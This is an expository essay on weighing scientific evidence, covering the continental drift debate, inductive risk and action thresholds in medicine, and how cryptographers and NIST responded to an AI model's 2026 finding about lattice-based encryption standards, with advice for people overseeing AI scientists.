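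Part of judging significance is deciding whether the question deserved an answer, and that part has no outcome to check. The overseer can still add a sentence explaining why the question deserved one, so that a later reader can see whether people's values have changed or only their information.

She should also make entries for a random sample of the results she considers unimportant, and check on them at the same dates. Otherwise the record will show only how often she overrated a result. By 2041 it will also show whether the results people were using after two years were the ones that lasted, and therefore how far to trust a two-year score.

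## Accepting a new theory: continental drift

Geologists disagreed for half a century about whether to believe in continental drift, though hardly anyone doubted that it would matter if it were true. On 6 January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved thousands of kilometres apart. Jacoby (2012), in *100 years of mobilism*, writes that the idea shocked them. Most geologists rejected it until the 1960s and then accepted it within a few years. Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but wrong about what moved them and how fast.

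### Wegener's case

Others before Wegener had noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America look as if they would fit together. Wegener also checked whether the rocks and fossils on either side matched. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, have been found only in southern Africa and South America. A folded mountain belt reaches the sea in South Africa, and a similar one appears near Buenos Aires. South Africa, India, Australia and South America all have debris that glaciers left about 300 million years ago, when swamp forests that later became coal were growing in Europe and North America. That ice would have reached into the tropics if the continents had been where they are now, but if they were joined, the glacial deposits would surround the south pole and the coal forests would lie near the equator.

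Wegener compared this to reassembling a torn newspaper and finding that the lines of print continue across the tear. He put the odds at ten to one for a single match, counted six that he considered independent, and multiplied to get a million to one. The multiplication is correct only if the matches really are independent.

The older theory was that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. Wegener (1920), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, tested this with a calculation. The Alps, now about 150 km wide, would measure up to 1,200 km with their folds flattened out. A shortening of 1,200 km is 3% of the Earth's circumference. Rock and metal shrink by about 0.0000125 of their length for each degree of cooling, so the Earth would have had to cool by

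0.03 ÷ 0.0000125 = 2,400 °C

just to produce the most recent mountains. Radioactive heat meant that it might not be cooling at all.

Supporters of shrinkage explained the fossils by saying that animals had crossed land that later sank to become ocean floor. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, a principle called isostasy. Scandinavia had lost the weight of its ice sheet and was still rising by about a metre per century. A sunken continent would also rise again, because its rock is lighter than the rock beneath it.

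Many American geologists held instead that continents and oceans had kept their places since early in the Earth's history. To account for the fossils, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed narrow land bridges that had risen from the sea floor and sunk again. Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the fossils were the only evidence for these bridges.

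### A missing force and disputed matches

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents. The Earth's rotation pushes floating continents very slightly towards the equator, and the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun drags them westward. The push towards the equator exists, and Krause (2007), in *Die Polfluchtkraft*, describes an experiment from 1927 meant to demonstrate it. But the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed in his 1924 book *The Earth* that Wegener's forces were far too weak. A rough calculation gives the scale of the problem. The push towards the equator is at most about three millionths of a continent's weight. If the continent is 5,000 km long, the pressure at its front edge is no more than the pressure under

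5,000,000 m × 0.000003 = 15 m

of rock. To raise a mountain range several kilometres high, the continent would have to press hundreds of times harder.

Jeffreys also argued from earthquake records that the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, was too stiff for continents to move through. This argument was weaker, because earthquake waves show how rock responds within seconds, and the rise of Scandinavia showed that the same rock flows over thousands of years.

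In the late 1920s the English geologist Arthur Holmes offered a better mechanism. He suggested that radioactive heat keeps the mantle circulating slowly, like soup over a low flame. Where a current rises under a continent and spreads out, it pulls the continent apart and carries the pieces away, and new ocean floor forms in the gap. This is close to the modern explanation. Nobody could observe the currents, though, so Holmes had shown that drift was possible but had added no evidence that it had happened.

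*To Reconcile Historical Geology with Isostasy* relates that American geologists learned of the theory through an English translation published in 1924. In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. The organiser, Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured drift, but many American contributors did not. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago listed eighteen objections and repeated a colleague's remark that anyone who accepted Wegener's theory would have to forget everything geologists had learned in 70 years and start again.

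Some critics disputed the matches themselves. Wegmann (1948), in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions*, observed that part of a fish's body and a fish's tail don't necessarily come from the same fish. Supporters of drift had published reconstructions that put the same stretch of East Greenland in places nearly 1,300 km apart. Geophysicists had found nearly 3,000 m of younger sediment at the edge of the British continental shelf, so an old continent could not have torn along that edge.

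More careful mapping could settle complaints like these. The lack of a known force that could move continents was a different kind of problem. It was a reason to think drift unlikely, but geologists still had to explain the fossils and glacial deposits, and the other theories explained them badly.

### The longitude test

Wegener knew of a test that avoided both difficulties. If the continents are moving, the distances between them are changing, and astronomers could try to measure the change. In the first edition of his book, he called measuring the change in longitude across the Atlantic the *experimentum crucis*, the deciding experiment.

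Wegener estimated speeds by dividing the present distance between two places by the time since they had separated. He thought Greenland had left Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago. On that assumption, Sabine Island, off East Greenland, was moving away from Bear Island, north of Norway, at 11 to 21 m a year.

Expeditions determined the longitude of Sabine Island in 1823 and 1870 by observing the Moon. J. P. Koch repeated the measurement in 1907 from a harbour further north that surveyors had linked to the island. According to Wegener, the island appeared to have moved west by 420 m between 1823 and 1870 and by 1,190 m between 1870 and 1907, or 9 and then 32 m a year. The stated errors of the three measurements were 124, 124 and 256 m. The later shift was therefore more than four times its error of √(124² + 256²) ≈ 284 m. Wegener thought one could hardly exaggerate the importance of this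 result.

Greenland had in fact moved less than a metre between 1870 and 1907. It began to separate from Europe about 55 million years ago, and 1,070 km in 55 million years is about 2 cm a year. The stated errors were much too small because they reflected only how well each expedition's observations agreed with one another, which would not reveal a mistake that affected them all equally. Wegmann notes that Koch himself had warned of "very serious uncertainty".

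Radio time signals then made observations of the Moon unnecessary. An observer could calculate longitude from the difference between local time, found from the stars, and Greenwich time, received by radio. At Kornok in West Greenland, one second of time corresponds to about 200 m. Danish surveyors measured Kornok's longitude in 1922 and 1927 and found a difference of 0.9 seconds, or about 180 m in five years.

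Salomon-Calvi (1931), in *Epeirophorese*, asked specialists how to interpret the 0.9-second difference between the 1922 and 1927 measurements. One of them, Kohlschütter in Potsdam, estimated that the known fluctuations in time signals could produce an error of at most about 0.1 seconds. But observers also differ in how quickly they register a star crossing the wire in the telescope, usually by 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, though one pair of astronomers differed by a full second. The 1922 observer had probably called out to an assistant who read the clock, whereas the 1927 observer used a device that removed most of the personal delay. Having the two men observe side by side in 1927 would have shown roughly how much of the 0.9 seconds came from this change, but apparently nobody arranged it. Kohlschütter still thought a real shift was very likely.

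In 1932 the Norwegian Hans Jelstrup put Sabine Island 615 m west of its 1870 position. The Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory* reported that he attributed 250 m of this to real drift, after allowing for every error he could think of. This was the fourth comparison in a row that seemed to support Wegener, and all four found movement at least 200 times the true rate. Geologists who ignored these measurements were right to do so, although Wegener's theory was true.

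The results across the Atlantic were different. In 1930 the geodesist R. Livländer combined the available measurements and estimated America's movement relative to Europe at −21 ± 28 cm a year, which is no detectable movement. Wegener had calculated 2.4 m a year for Newfoundland and Ireland, though he expected the present speed to be lower. Livländer's result was strong evidence against a drift of metres a year, but almost none against a drift of centimetres a year.

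How long would a real detection have taken? Suppose each measurement has a typical error σ and the land moves at speed *v*. The difference between two measurements then has a typical error of √2 × σ. An astronomer who wants a shift three times that large has to wait

T = 3 × √2 × σ ÷ *v* ≈ 4.2 σ/*v*

| Method | Error of one measurement | Wait at 10 m a year | Wait at 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
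| Moon observations, 1870 (stated error) | 124 m | 53 years | 26,000 years |
| Radio longitudes, 1920s | 20 m | 8.5 years | 4,200 years |
| Later observations of stars | 1 m | 5 months | 210 years |
| Radio telescopes, early 1980s | 4 cm | 6 days | 8.5 years |

The 20 m in the table corresponds to Kohlschütter's worst-case error of 0.1 seconds at Kornok. Even with an error five times smaller, the wait would have been about 850 years. *Very Long Baseline Interferometry Applied to Geophysics* gives the figure of a metre for star observations. The test would have been fairly quick at the speed Wegener proposed, but at the real speed nobody alive in 1930 could have completed it with the instruments of the time.

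Very long baseline interferometry, the method in the last row, made a direct test possible. Two radio telescopes on different continents record the same signals from very distant objects in space, and atomic clocks are used to measure the small differences in arrival time. Researchers can calculate the distance between the telescopes from these differences for several objects. *Geodesy by radio interferometry* (Herring, Shapiro and colleagues, 1986) analysed 211 observing sessions from November 1979 to August 1984 and found that telescopes in North America and Sweden were moving apart by 19 ± 10 mm a year. Geological evidence covering about the last million years had implied 15 to 17 mm a year.

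Herring and colleagues would have stated an error of only 2 mm a year if they had considered just the scatter in their data. They stated a much larger one because errors in their model of the atmosphere affected sessions weeks apart in the same way. Koch and Wegener had not allowed for such shared errors in their error figures. The measured speed was 1.9 times its error, which was not yet conclusive. In Science Musings' *Consider the drift*, a column about these measurements, the geodesist Douglas Robertson said that if the motion wasn't significant yet, it was very close. Geoscience Australia's *Very Long Baseline Interferometry* dates the first direct confirmation to the end of the 1980s.

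### What changed geologists' minds

By then most geologists had believed in drift for well over a decade. The evidence that persuaded them was indirect, and some of it came from the magnetism of old rocks. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field and keep that direction. The field is horizontal near the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, so the tilt *I* of a rock's magnetism gives the latitude λ at which the rock formed:

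tan *I* = 2 tan λ

A tilt of 60°, for example, means a latitude of about 41°. Researchers can combine this latitude with the compass direction to work out where the pole lay when the rock formed.

In the 1950s the British geophysicist Keith Runcorn and others used this method to trace the pole's apparent path over hundreds of millions of years. European and North American rocks gave different paths. A wandering pole could have explained either path alone, but not both, because the Earth has only one north magnetic pole. The consistent difference between the paths disappeared when Runcorn assumed that the two continents had once been joined, and he came to support drift. Few geologists followed him. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites two explanations from historians: most geologists did not know the method well enough to appreciate the result, and the specialists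 disagreed among themselves, so outsiders waited.

Wegmann wrote in 1948 that most of the proof lay under water, which left everybody free to answer "according to his own temper and pleasure". Echo sounders then revealed that the ridge down the middle of the Atlantic is part of a system running through all the oceans. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that hot rock rises at these ridges and hardens into new sea floor, which moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the mantle at deep trenches. In this theory, known as sea-floor spreading, continents move with the rock beneath them instead of ploughing through it, so it no longer mattered that the forces Wegener had proposed were weak.

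The following year Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge worked out a way to test it. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and each new strip of sea floor should record the field's direction as it hardens. The sea floor should therefore have magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on both sides. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

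The prediction was precise because geologists were dating the reversals from lava on land. They put the latest one at about 700,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 4.5 cm a year, the edge of the central stripe should lie

700,000 years × 4.5 cm = 31.5 km

from the crest on each side. Once that stripe has fixed the speed, the dates of the earlier reversals determine where all the other stripes should be, as long as the speed has stayed constant. In 1966 researchers published a profile that the ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. Its two halves were almost mirror images, and the stripes matched the dated reversals.

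Earthquakes provided a test that did not depend on magnetism. In many places a fracture cuts across a ridge, and the ridge continues some distance to one side. If the fracture had broken an old ridge and pushed the pieces apart, its two sides should still slip in the direction of the offset during earthquakes. In 1965 Tuzo Wilson, a Canadian geophysicist, pointed out that if both pieces of ridge are producing new floor, the floor between them should slip the opposite way. Two years later Lynn Sykes used seismograph records to show that it slipped in the direction Wilson had predicted. Other seismologists traced earthquakes hundreds of kilometres down beneath the trenches, where Hess had said the floor was sinking. By 1968 researchers had combined all this into plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates carrying both continents and sea floor.

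Opinion changed quickly, though some geologists held out. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, notes that distinguished scientists rejected Hess's theory at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, two years before the *Eltanin* profile. By 1970 Wilson was describing the change as a continuation of the Copernican revolution, according to *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), and by 1971 students could read in an introductory textbook that a revolution had taken place. Yet one critic wrote in 1972 that the continents "have almost certainly not moved". Nitecki and colleagues surveyed geologists in the 1970s and found that whether they accepted the theory depended little on how well they knew the literature.

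### Whether geologists were wrong to reject drift

Philosophers were slow to study the debate over continental drift. *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology* (1981) complained that, as far as its author knew, no journal in the philosophy of science had mentioned drift. Since then, philosophers and historians have disagreed about whether geologists had good reasons for rejecting drift.

The historian Naomi Oreskes attributes American geologists' hostility to continental drift to their working standards. They believed in weighing several hypotheses at once and distrusted Wegener for arguing so hard for one. They inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that the past resembled the present, and moving continents undermined that assumption. They had also produced much useful data with a simple model of isostasy in which the crust reaches the same depth everywhere. Drift conflicted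 with that model because colliding continents would have thickened the crust in places and given mountains deep roots.

This helps to explain why Americans resisted more than Europeans did. The lack of a known force that could move continents can't explain the difference, because Europeans lacked one too. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science-education group NCSE, adds that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence was. But American geologists did not always follow the standards they professed. Rollin Chamberlin's father had written the classic statement of the method of several hypotheses, yet the philosopher Ronald Giere argues that at the 1926 symposium Rollin was defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed and paid little attention to the method.

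Šešelja and the philosopher Erik Weber distinguish between pursuing a theory and accepting it. Using criteria like those she and Straßer applied to ulcers, they argue that drift was worth pursuing in the 1920s and 1930s, so it was irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of pursuit. Their argument does not extend to refusing to accept drift as true. The distinction fits the record well because the theory was improving in those years, most clearly through Holmes's work on convection. It does not settle how strongly a geologist who neither pursued nor dismissed drift should have believed in it.

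Pellegrini objects to comparing two theories on paper and then assuming that scientists chose the better one because it was better. He describes a long contest between two styles of thought, one in which the world is fixed and one in which it changes. In his account, the second won as its supporters took over decisive university positions around the 1970s. Weber and Šešelja reply that geologists had a good reason to oppose Wegener, because accepted physics made his theory implausible. They add that the theory geologists accepted in the 1960s was Hess's, which differed from Wegener's in crucial respects.

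Pellegrini's account explains why the critics who saw the same magnetic profiles as everyone else were not persuaded. It explains less well why Runcorn's own data changed his mind, or why opinion changed so quickly after 1966. The survey result also supports the account less strongly than Pellegrini suggests. A palaeontologist may accept plate tectonics because she trusts seismologists, without reading their papers, but her acceptance still depends on their evidence.

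Fano and Macchia try to calculate how strongly geologists should have believed in drift in the 1930s. They start with a probability of 0.05, because the theory was speculative and conflicted with established habits of thought. For each kind of evidence they then estimate how probable it was if drift was true and if it was false:

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
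| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American data on isostasy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

A probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. The six ratios multiply to 81, so the odds become 81 to 19 and the probability rises to 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift was not rational. They report that modest changes to the starting probability make little difference.

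Other changes to the calculation make a large difference. It treats the evidence from climates, fossils and rocks as independent, which was not entirely true. Fossil plants were also evidence about climate, and Wegener judged all three kinds of evidence against the same reconstruction of the continents. If the three count as one piece of evidence, the ratios multiply to 1 and the probability stays at 0.05. If they count as two, the probability rises to 0.32. Wegener's odds of a million to one also assume that the evidence was independent.

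The lack of direct evidence, on the other hand, may carry too much weight. Nobody in the 1930s could have detected movement of 2 cm a year, so failing to detect it was about equally likely whether or not the continents moved. Setting that likelihood ratio to 1 and leaving the other figures unchanged raises the probability of drift to 0.97. Wegener himself proposed movement of metres a year, so the failure to detect it across the Atlantic was a real problem for his version of the theory.

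Reasonable choices therefore give values from 0.05 to 0.97. A geologist in 1930 could rationally have doubted drift, but the certainty with which many dismissed it is hard to justify.

### Judging a theory from an AI scientist

If an AI scientist presents a theory like Wegener's, with a long list of matches, no convincing mechanism and one striking measurement, the person overseeing it should sort the objections by type before weighing them. Doubts about the data call for a check that doesn't rely on the original method, such as a second instrument or an analysis written by someone else. Comparing the observers in 1927, which nobody did, would have been such a check and would have taken little extra effort.

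A missing mechanism makes the theory less probable, but the observations still need explaining. The overseer should also ask how many mechanisms the critics have ruled out. Jeffreys ruled out two weak forces, but his calculation did not apply to Holmes's convection currents.

She can then have the system list the questions on which the rival theories give different answers, together with the instrument that would settle each one. For drift in 1930, the list might have looked like this, with the dates added in hindsight:

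| Question | If continents move | If they stay put | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Atlantic getting wider? | Yes, at an unknown speed | No | Distances accurate to centimetres (1980s) |
| What lies beneath the Atlantic? | Young sea floor | Old sea floor or sunken land | Surveys and samples of the deep sea floor (1950s and 1960s) |
| Where was the magnetic pole in the past? | Rocks on different continents disagree | They agree | Sensitive magnetometers (1950s) |

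Before relying on such a test, the overseer should work out how long it would take to give a result across the full range of plausible values. Wegener did this calculation only for the speeds he expected. If he had allowed for the continents separating tens of millions of years ago, he would have seen that longitude measurements could not settle the question in his lifetime, and that the sea floor was a better place to look for evidence.

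Finally, she should record a probability instead of a yes or no, with separate figures for the central claim and the particular version of it. A careful geologist in 1930 might have put 0.3 on the continents having moved and 0.02 on Greenland moving more than a metre a year. A probability of 0.3 is easily enough to justify building a magnetometer, but not rewriting the textbooks. A language model trained only on texts from before 1930 could give its own estimate for comparison.

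An AI scientist can produce hundreds of supporting matches in a day, so a large number of them is weak evidence. The overseer should have them grouped by the assumptions they depend on and count each group roughly once. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies the odds of drift by how much more likely that evidence is with drift than without it, as Fano and Macchia do. If she judges the disagreement between the polar paths ten times more likely with drift, a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.81. If the *Eltanin* profile is twenty times more likely with drift, that becomes 0.99. An AI scientist that had already reached 0.99 because of the Greenland longitudes would have been right, but she would still have good reason to check how it handles stated errors before trusting its next theory.

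## Deciding whether a finding is safe to act on

How much evidence people need before acting on a finding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In 1930, a 30% chance that the continents had moved was a good enough reason to build a magnetometer, because an unneeded magnetometer wastes only money. The same chance that a drug works is a poor reason to sell it if it might also kill people. People also can't always put off a decision for fifty years, as geologists did with continental drift. A regulator who waits for better evidence about a drug is deciding that patients will go without it in the meantime.

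### Whether scientists should weigh the costs

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

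Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who plans to give it to children needs to be surer than a vet who plans to give it to animals, so no single verdict on the batch suits them both. Both can use a probability, though, by weighing it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

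Rudner had foreseen this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted the claim that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a statement about it.

Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists make choices that affect the result long before they calculate a probability. In one study, rats were exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from that study and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Classifying the borderline slides as cancerous rather than harmless makes dioxin look more dangerous. A regulator who receives only the final probability can't tell how the pathologists classified those slides.

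Jeffrey's division of labour still makes sense, since the people who use a finding have different things to lose. Douglas's point is a reason to send them more than one number. The pathologists could have calculated the cancer risk twice, once with every borderline slide counted as a tumour and once with none. An AI scientist can do this for many such choices with little effort. If its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6 when the borderline cases are classified the other way, the overseer knows that the conclusion depends on that classification. She still has to ask which choices the system left out.

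### The action threshold

Suppose acting on a finding brings a net benefit *B* if the finding is true and a net harm *C* if it is false, while doing nothing brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the finding is true, acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is better than doing nothing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 20 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so people should act even though the finding is probably false. With *B* = 20 and *C* = 1,000, it is 1,000/1,020, or about 98%.

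Thresholds close to 100% are hard to apply, because few people can tell whether a judge who says 98% should have said 95%. Out of 100 findings, about two would be false at 98% and about five at 95%, and luck alone often produces a gap of three. An overseer would need to check a few hundred of an AI scientist's confident findings before she could reliably tell 98% from 95%.

People can often wait for a test, and this raises the threshold for acting immediately. Suppose a reliable test is on its way, and that if the finding is true, waiting for the result loses an amount *L* of the benefit. Waiting is then worth *p*(*B* − *L*) on average, because nobody will act on a false finding. Acting now is better only if

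*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

With *B* = 20, *C* = 1 and *L* = 2, the threshold rises from 5% to 33%. In an emergency where delay would lose the whole benefit, *L* equals *B* and the threshold falls back to 5%.

A reversible decision needs less evidence. Suppose *C* is 1,000, but people would notice the mistake early and stop after 1% of the harm. The harm is then 10, and the threshold falls from 98% to 10/30, or 33%. Much of this advantage disappears if people might miss the mistake. With a one-in-ten chance that nobody notices, the expected harm is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109, and the threshold rises to 84%.

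The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and *C* is usually the hardest to estimate because it includes harms nobody has thought of.

### Gastric freezing

In 1962 Owen Wangensteen, a prominent surgeon at the University of Minnesota, reported a way to treat duodenal ulcers without an operation. The patient swallowed a balloon, and a machine pumped very cold alcohol through it for about an hour to freeze the stomach lining so that it would make less acid. Wangensteen reported that acid production fell and the pain went away. Other doctors bought the machines and, by common estimates, treated more than 10,000 patients within a few years.

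His report had no comparison group. Ulcer pain comes and goes, and people tend to seek treatment when it is at its worst, so many patients would have improved anyway. Spending an hour attached to an impressive machine may also relieve pain, even if the treatment itself does nothing.

Julian Ruffin and colleagues published a proper test in 1969. They randomly assigned 160 patients to real or sham freezing. Every patient swallowed the same kind of balloon, but in the sham treatment the liquid inside it stayed near body temperature. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them knew who had received which treatment. Of the 82 patients who had the real treatment, 28 (34%) improved, compared with 30 (38%) of the 78 who had the sham. With groups of this size, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that freezing helped more than about 11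 patients in every 100.

Some patients bled after freezing or developed new stomach ulcers. Doctors had little reason to expose patients to that risk before a trial, because an ulcer is rarely an emergency and other treatments already existed. Even if freezing had worked, waiting two years would have lost only a small part of the benefit, so using it at once required strong evidence.

### The CAST trial

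People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. The drugs did so reliably, and a doctor could confirm this within days by recording the patient's heartbeat.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats also prevented deaths. Researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients for whom it had worked to either an active drug or a placebo. The planners were so confident the drugs would help that they originally designed the main statistical test to detect only a benefit.

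In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Researchers continued to test a third drug, moricizine, and 17 of 665 patients died in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

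A doctor could not have discovered this from her own patients. Among 20 patients like those in the trial, the expected number of deaths in ten months was less than one without the drugs and between one and two with them. Each death would have looked like a result of the heart disease she was treating.

The action threshold also depends heavily on harms that people have not foreseen. If the drugs had prevented three in ten of the deaths in the placebo group, they would have saved about 1 patient in 100. They actually killed about 5 in 100. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 5, a doctor should have been at least 83% sure that the drugs saved lives before prescribing them. A doctor who assumed that the drugs would at worst be useless and have mild side effects, say *C* = 0.1, would have set the threshold at 9%.

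### When a proxy outcome can be trusted

Doctors had relied on a proxy in both cases: stomach acid for ulcers and extra heartbeats for sudden death. Extra beats do predict death, but even a good predictor can mislead doctors about whether a treatment works. The beats may be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them does not repair the damage. The treatment may also cause harm that the proxy does not show. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract, which can set off a lethal rhythm in a damaged heart.

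In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter requirement, that a proxy should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know what happened to a patient's proxy, also knowing which treatment she had should not help them predict her outcome. One trial can seldom establish this, so researchers check whether changes in the proxy have matched changes in the outcome across many trials, preferably of treatments that work in different ways.

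Blood pressure has a good record by this standard. In 2016 Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, cut strokes by about 27%. Drugs that lower blood pressure by different mechanisms gave broadly similar protection. This is good evidence about another drug of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence about one with a new mechanism, which may have new side effects. The researchers who cleared the bacteria from ulcer patients did not need a proxy, because they also counted how many ulcers came back.

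Heavy selection makes a medical proxy less reliable, just as it does a citation score. If an AI scientist screens a million compounds and keeps the hundred that change the proxy most, some of those will change it in ways that the proxy's record with earlier drugs doesn't cover.

### The lattice cryptography results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an AI model's finding about the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, and organisations had to decide whether to keep adopting the standards. Most older encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, if anyone builds one. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved replacements. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems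 about these grids seem too hard even for a quantum computer to solve.

The two standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which keeps the keys small but might help an attacker. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking people why they did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The choice involved inductive risk. Larger keys would have slightly inconvenienced every user every day, while the extra structure carried an unknown chance of a serious failure.

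An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers.

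The proofs came with versions that a computer had checked in Lean. But *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a verified proof does not necessarily establish what a result means for security. That depends on the resources the attack would need against the systems people use.

Within two weeks, partly with the help of AI models, the panel estimated how much computation the attack would need. Even against the weakest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from practical.

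The attack is still important because its cost grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as a quantity called *n*, the size of each structured piece of the lattice, increases. An attack can be much worse than its predecessors at small sizes and much better at large ones. As an invented example, suppose an older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²):

| *n* | Older attack | New attack |
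|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,920 |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and increase security by using more pieces of that size, so they fall in the row where the new attack does worst. But if someone found a way to reduce the 20 in the invented formula to 1, the new attack would need only 2^64 steps at *n* = 256, far fewer than the older one.

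The panel could not determine whether real improvements of this kind are possible. Its members expected someone to improve the attack soon, and they called its effect on the computation needed to break the standards a key question. Just before the release, Aaronson wrote that the problems behind the standards could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but his view changed as the details came out. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the update he added once he had the paper. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of pieces, so the threat to real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

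The panel also did not rule out more efficient attacks on the standards using ordinary computers. It relied on Anthropic's statement that the company had found none. As with Palmer's search for stomach bacteria, finding nothing is informative only if the search could have found something that was there. The panel therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had put into each.

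The panel gave advice that makes sense whether or not the attack improves. It said organisations should keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM. It is usually paired with an older algorithm, which would still protect the traffic against ordinary computers if ML-KEM failed.

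The panel also recommended designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to do this while the systems keep running. Being able to replace a scheme makes the choice of algorithm easier to reverse, but it doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later. Someone whose data must stay secret for thirty years therefore needs more confidence in ML-KEM than someone protecting a password that expires next month.

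*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommended that organisations already using the standards do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was. Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result meant for the standards.

On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had said that its long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA was now lower. Both statements can be right, because confidence might fall from 99% to 97% and still be high. Most users could ignore a fall of that size, but it would matter to someone whose threshold was 98%. Neither NIST nor Anthropic gave a probability, so readers can't compare one with their own threshold, as Jeffrey intended.

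Cryptographers dropped another scheme much faster. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the public disclosure, although its designers had known of the attack since June. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so dropping it caused little disruption, whereas abandoning ML-KEM would mean changing software across much of the web.

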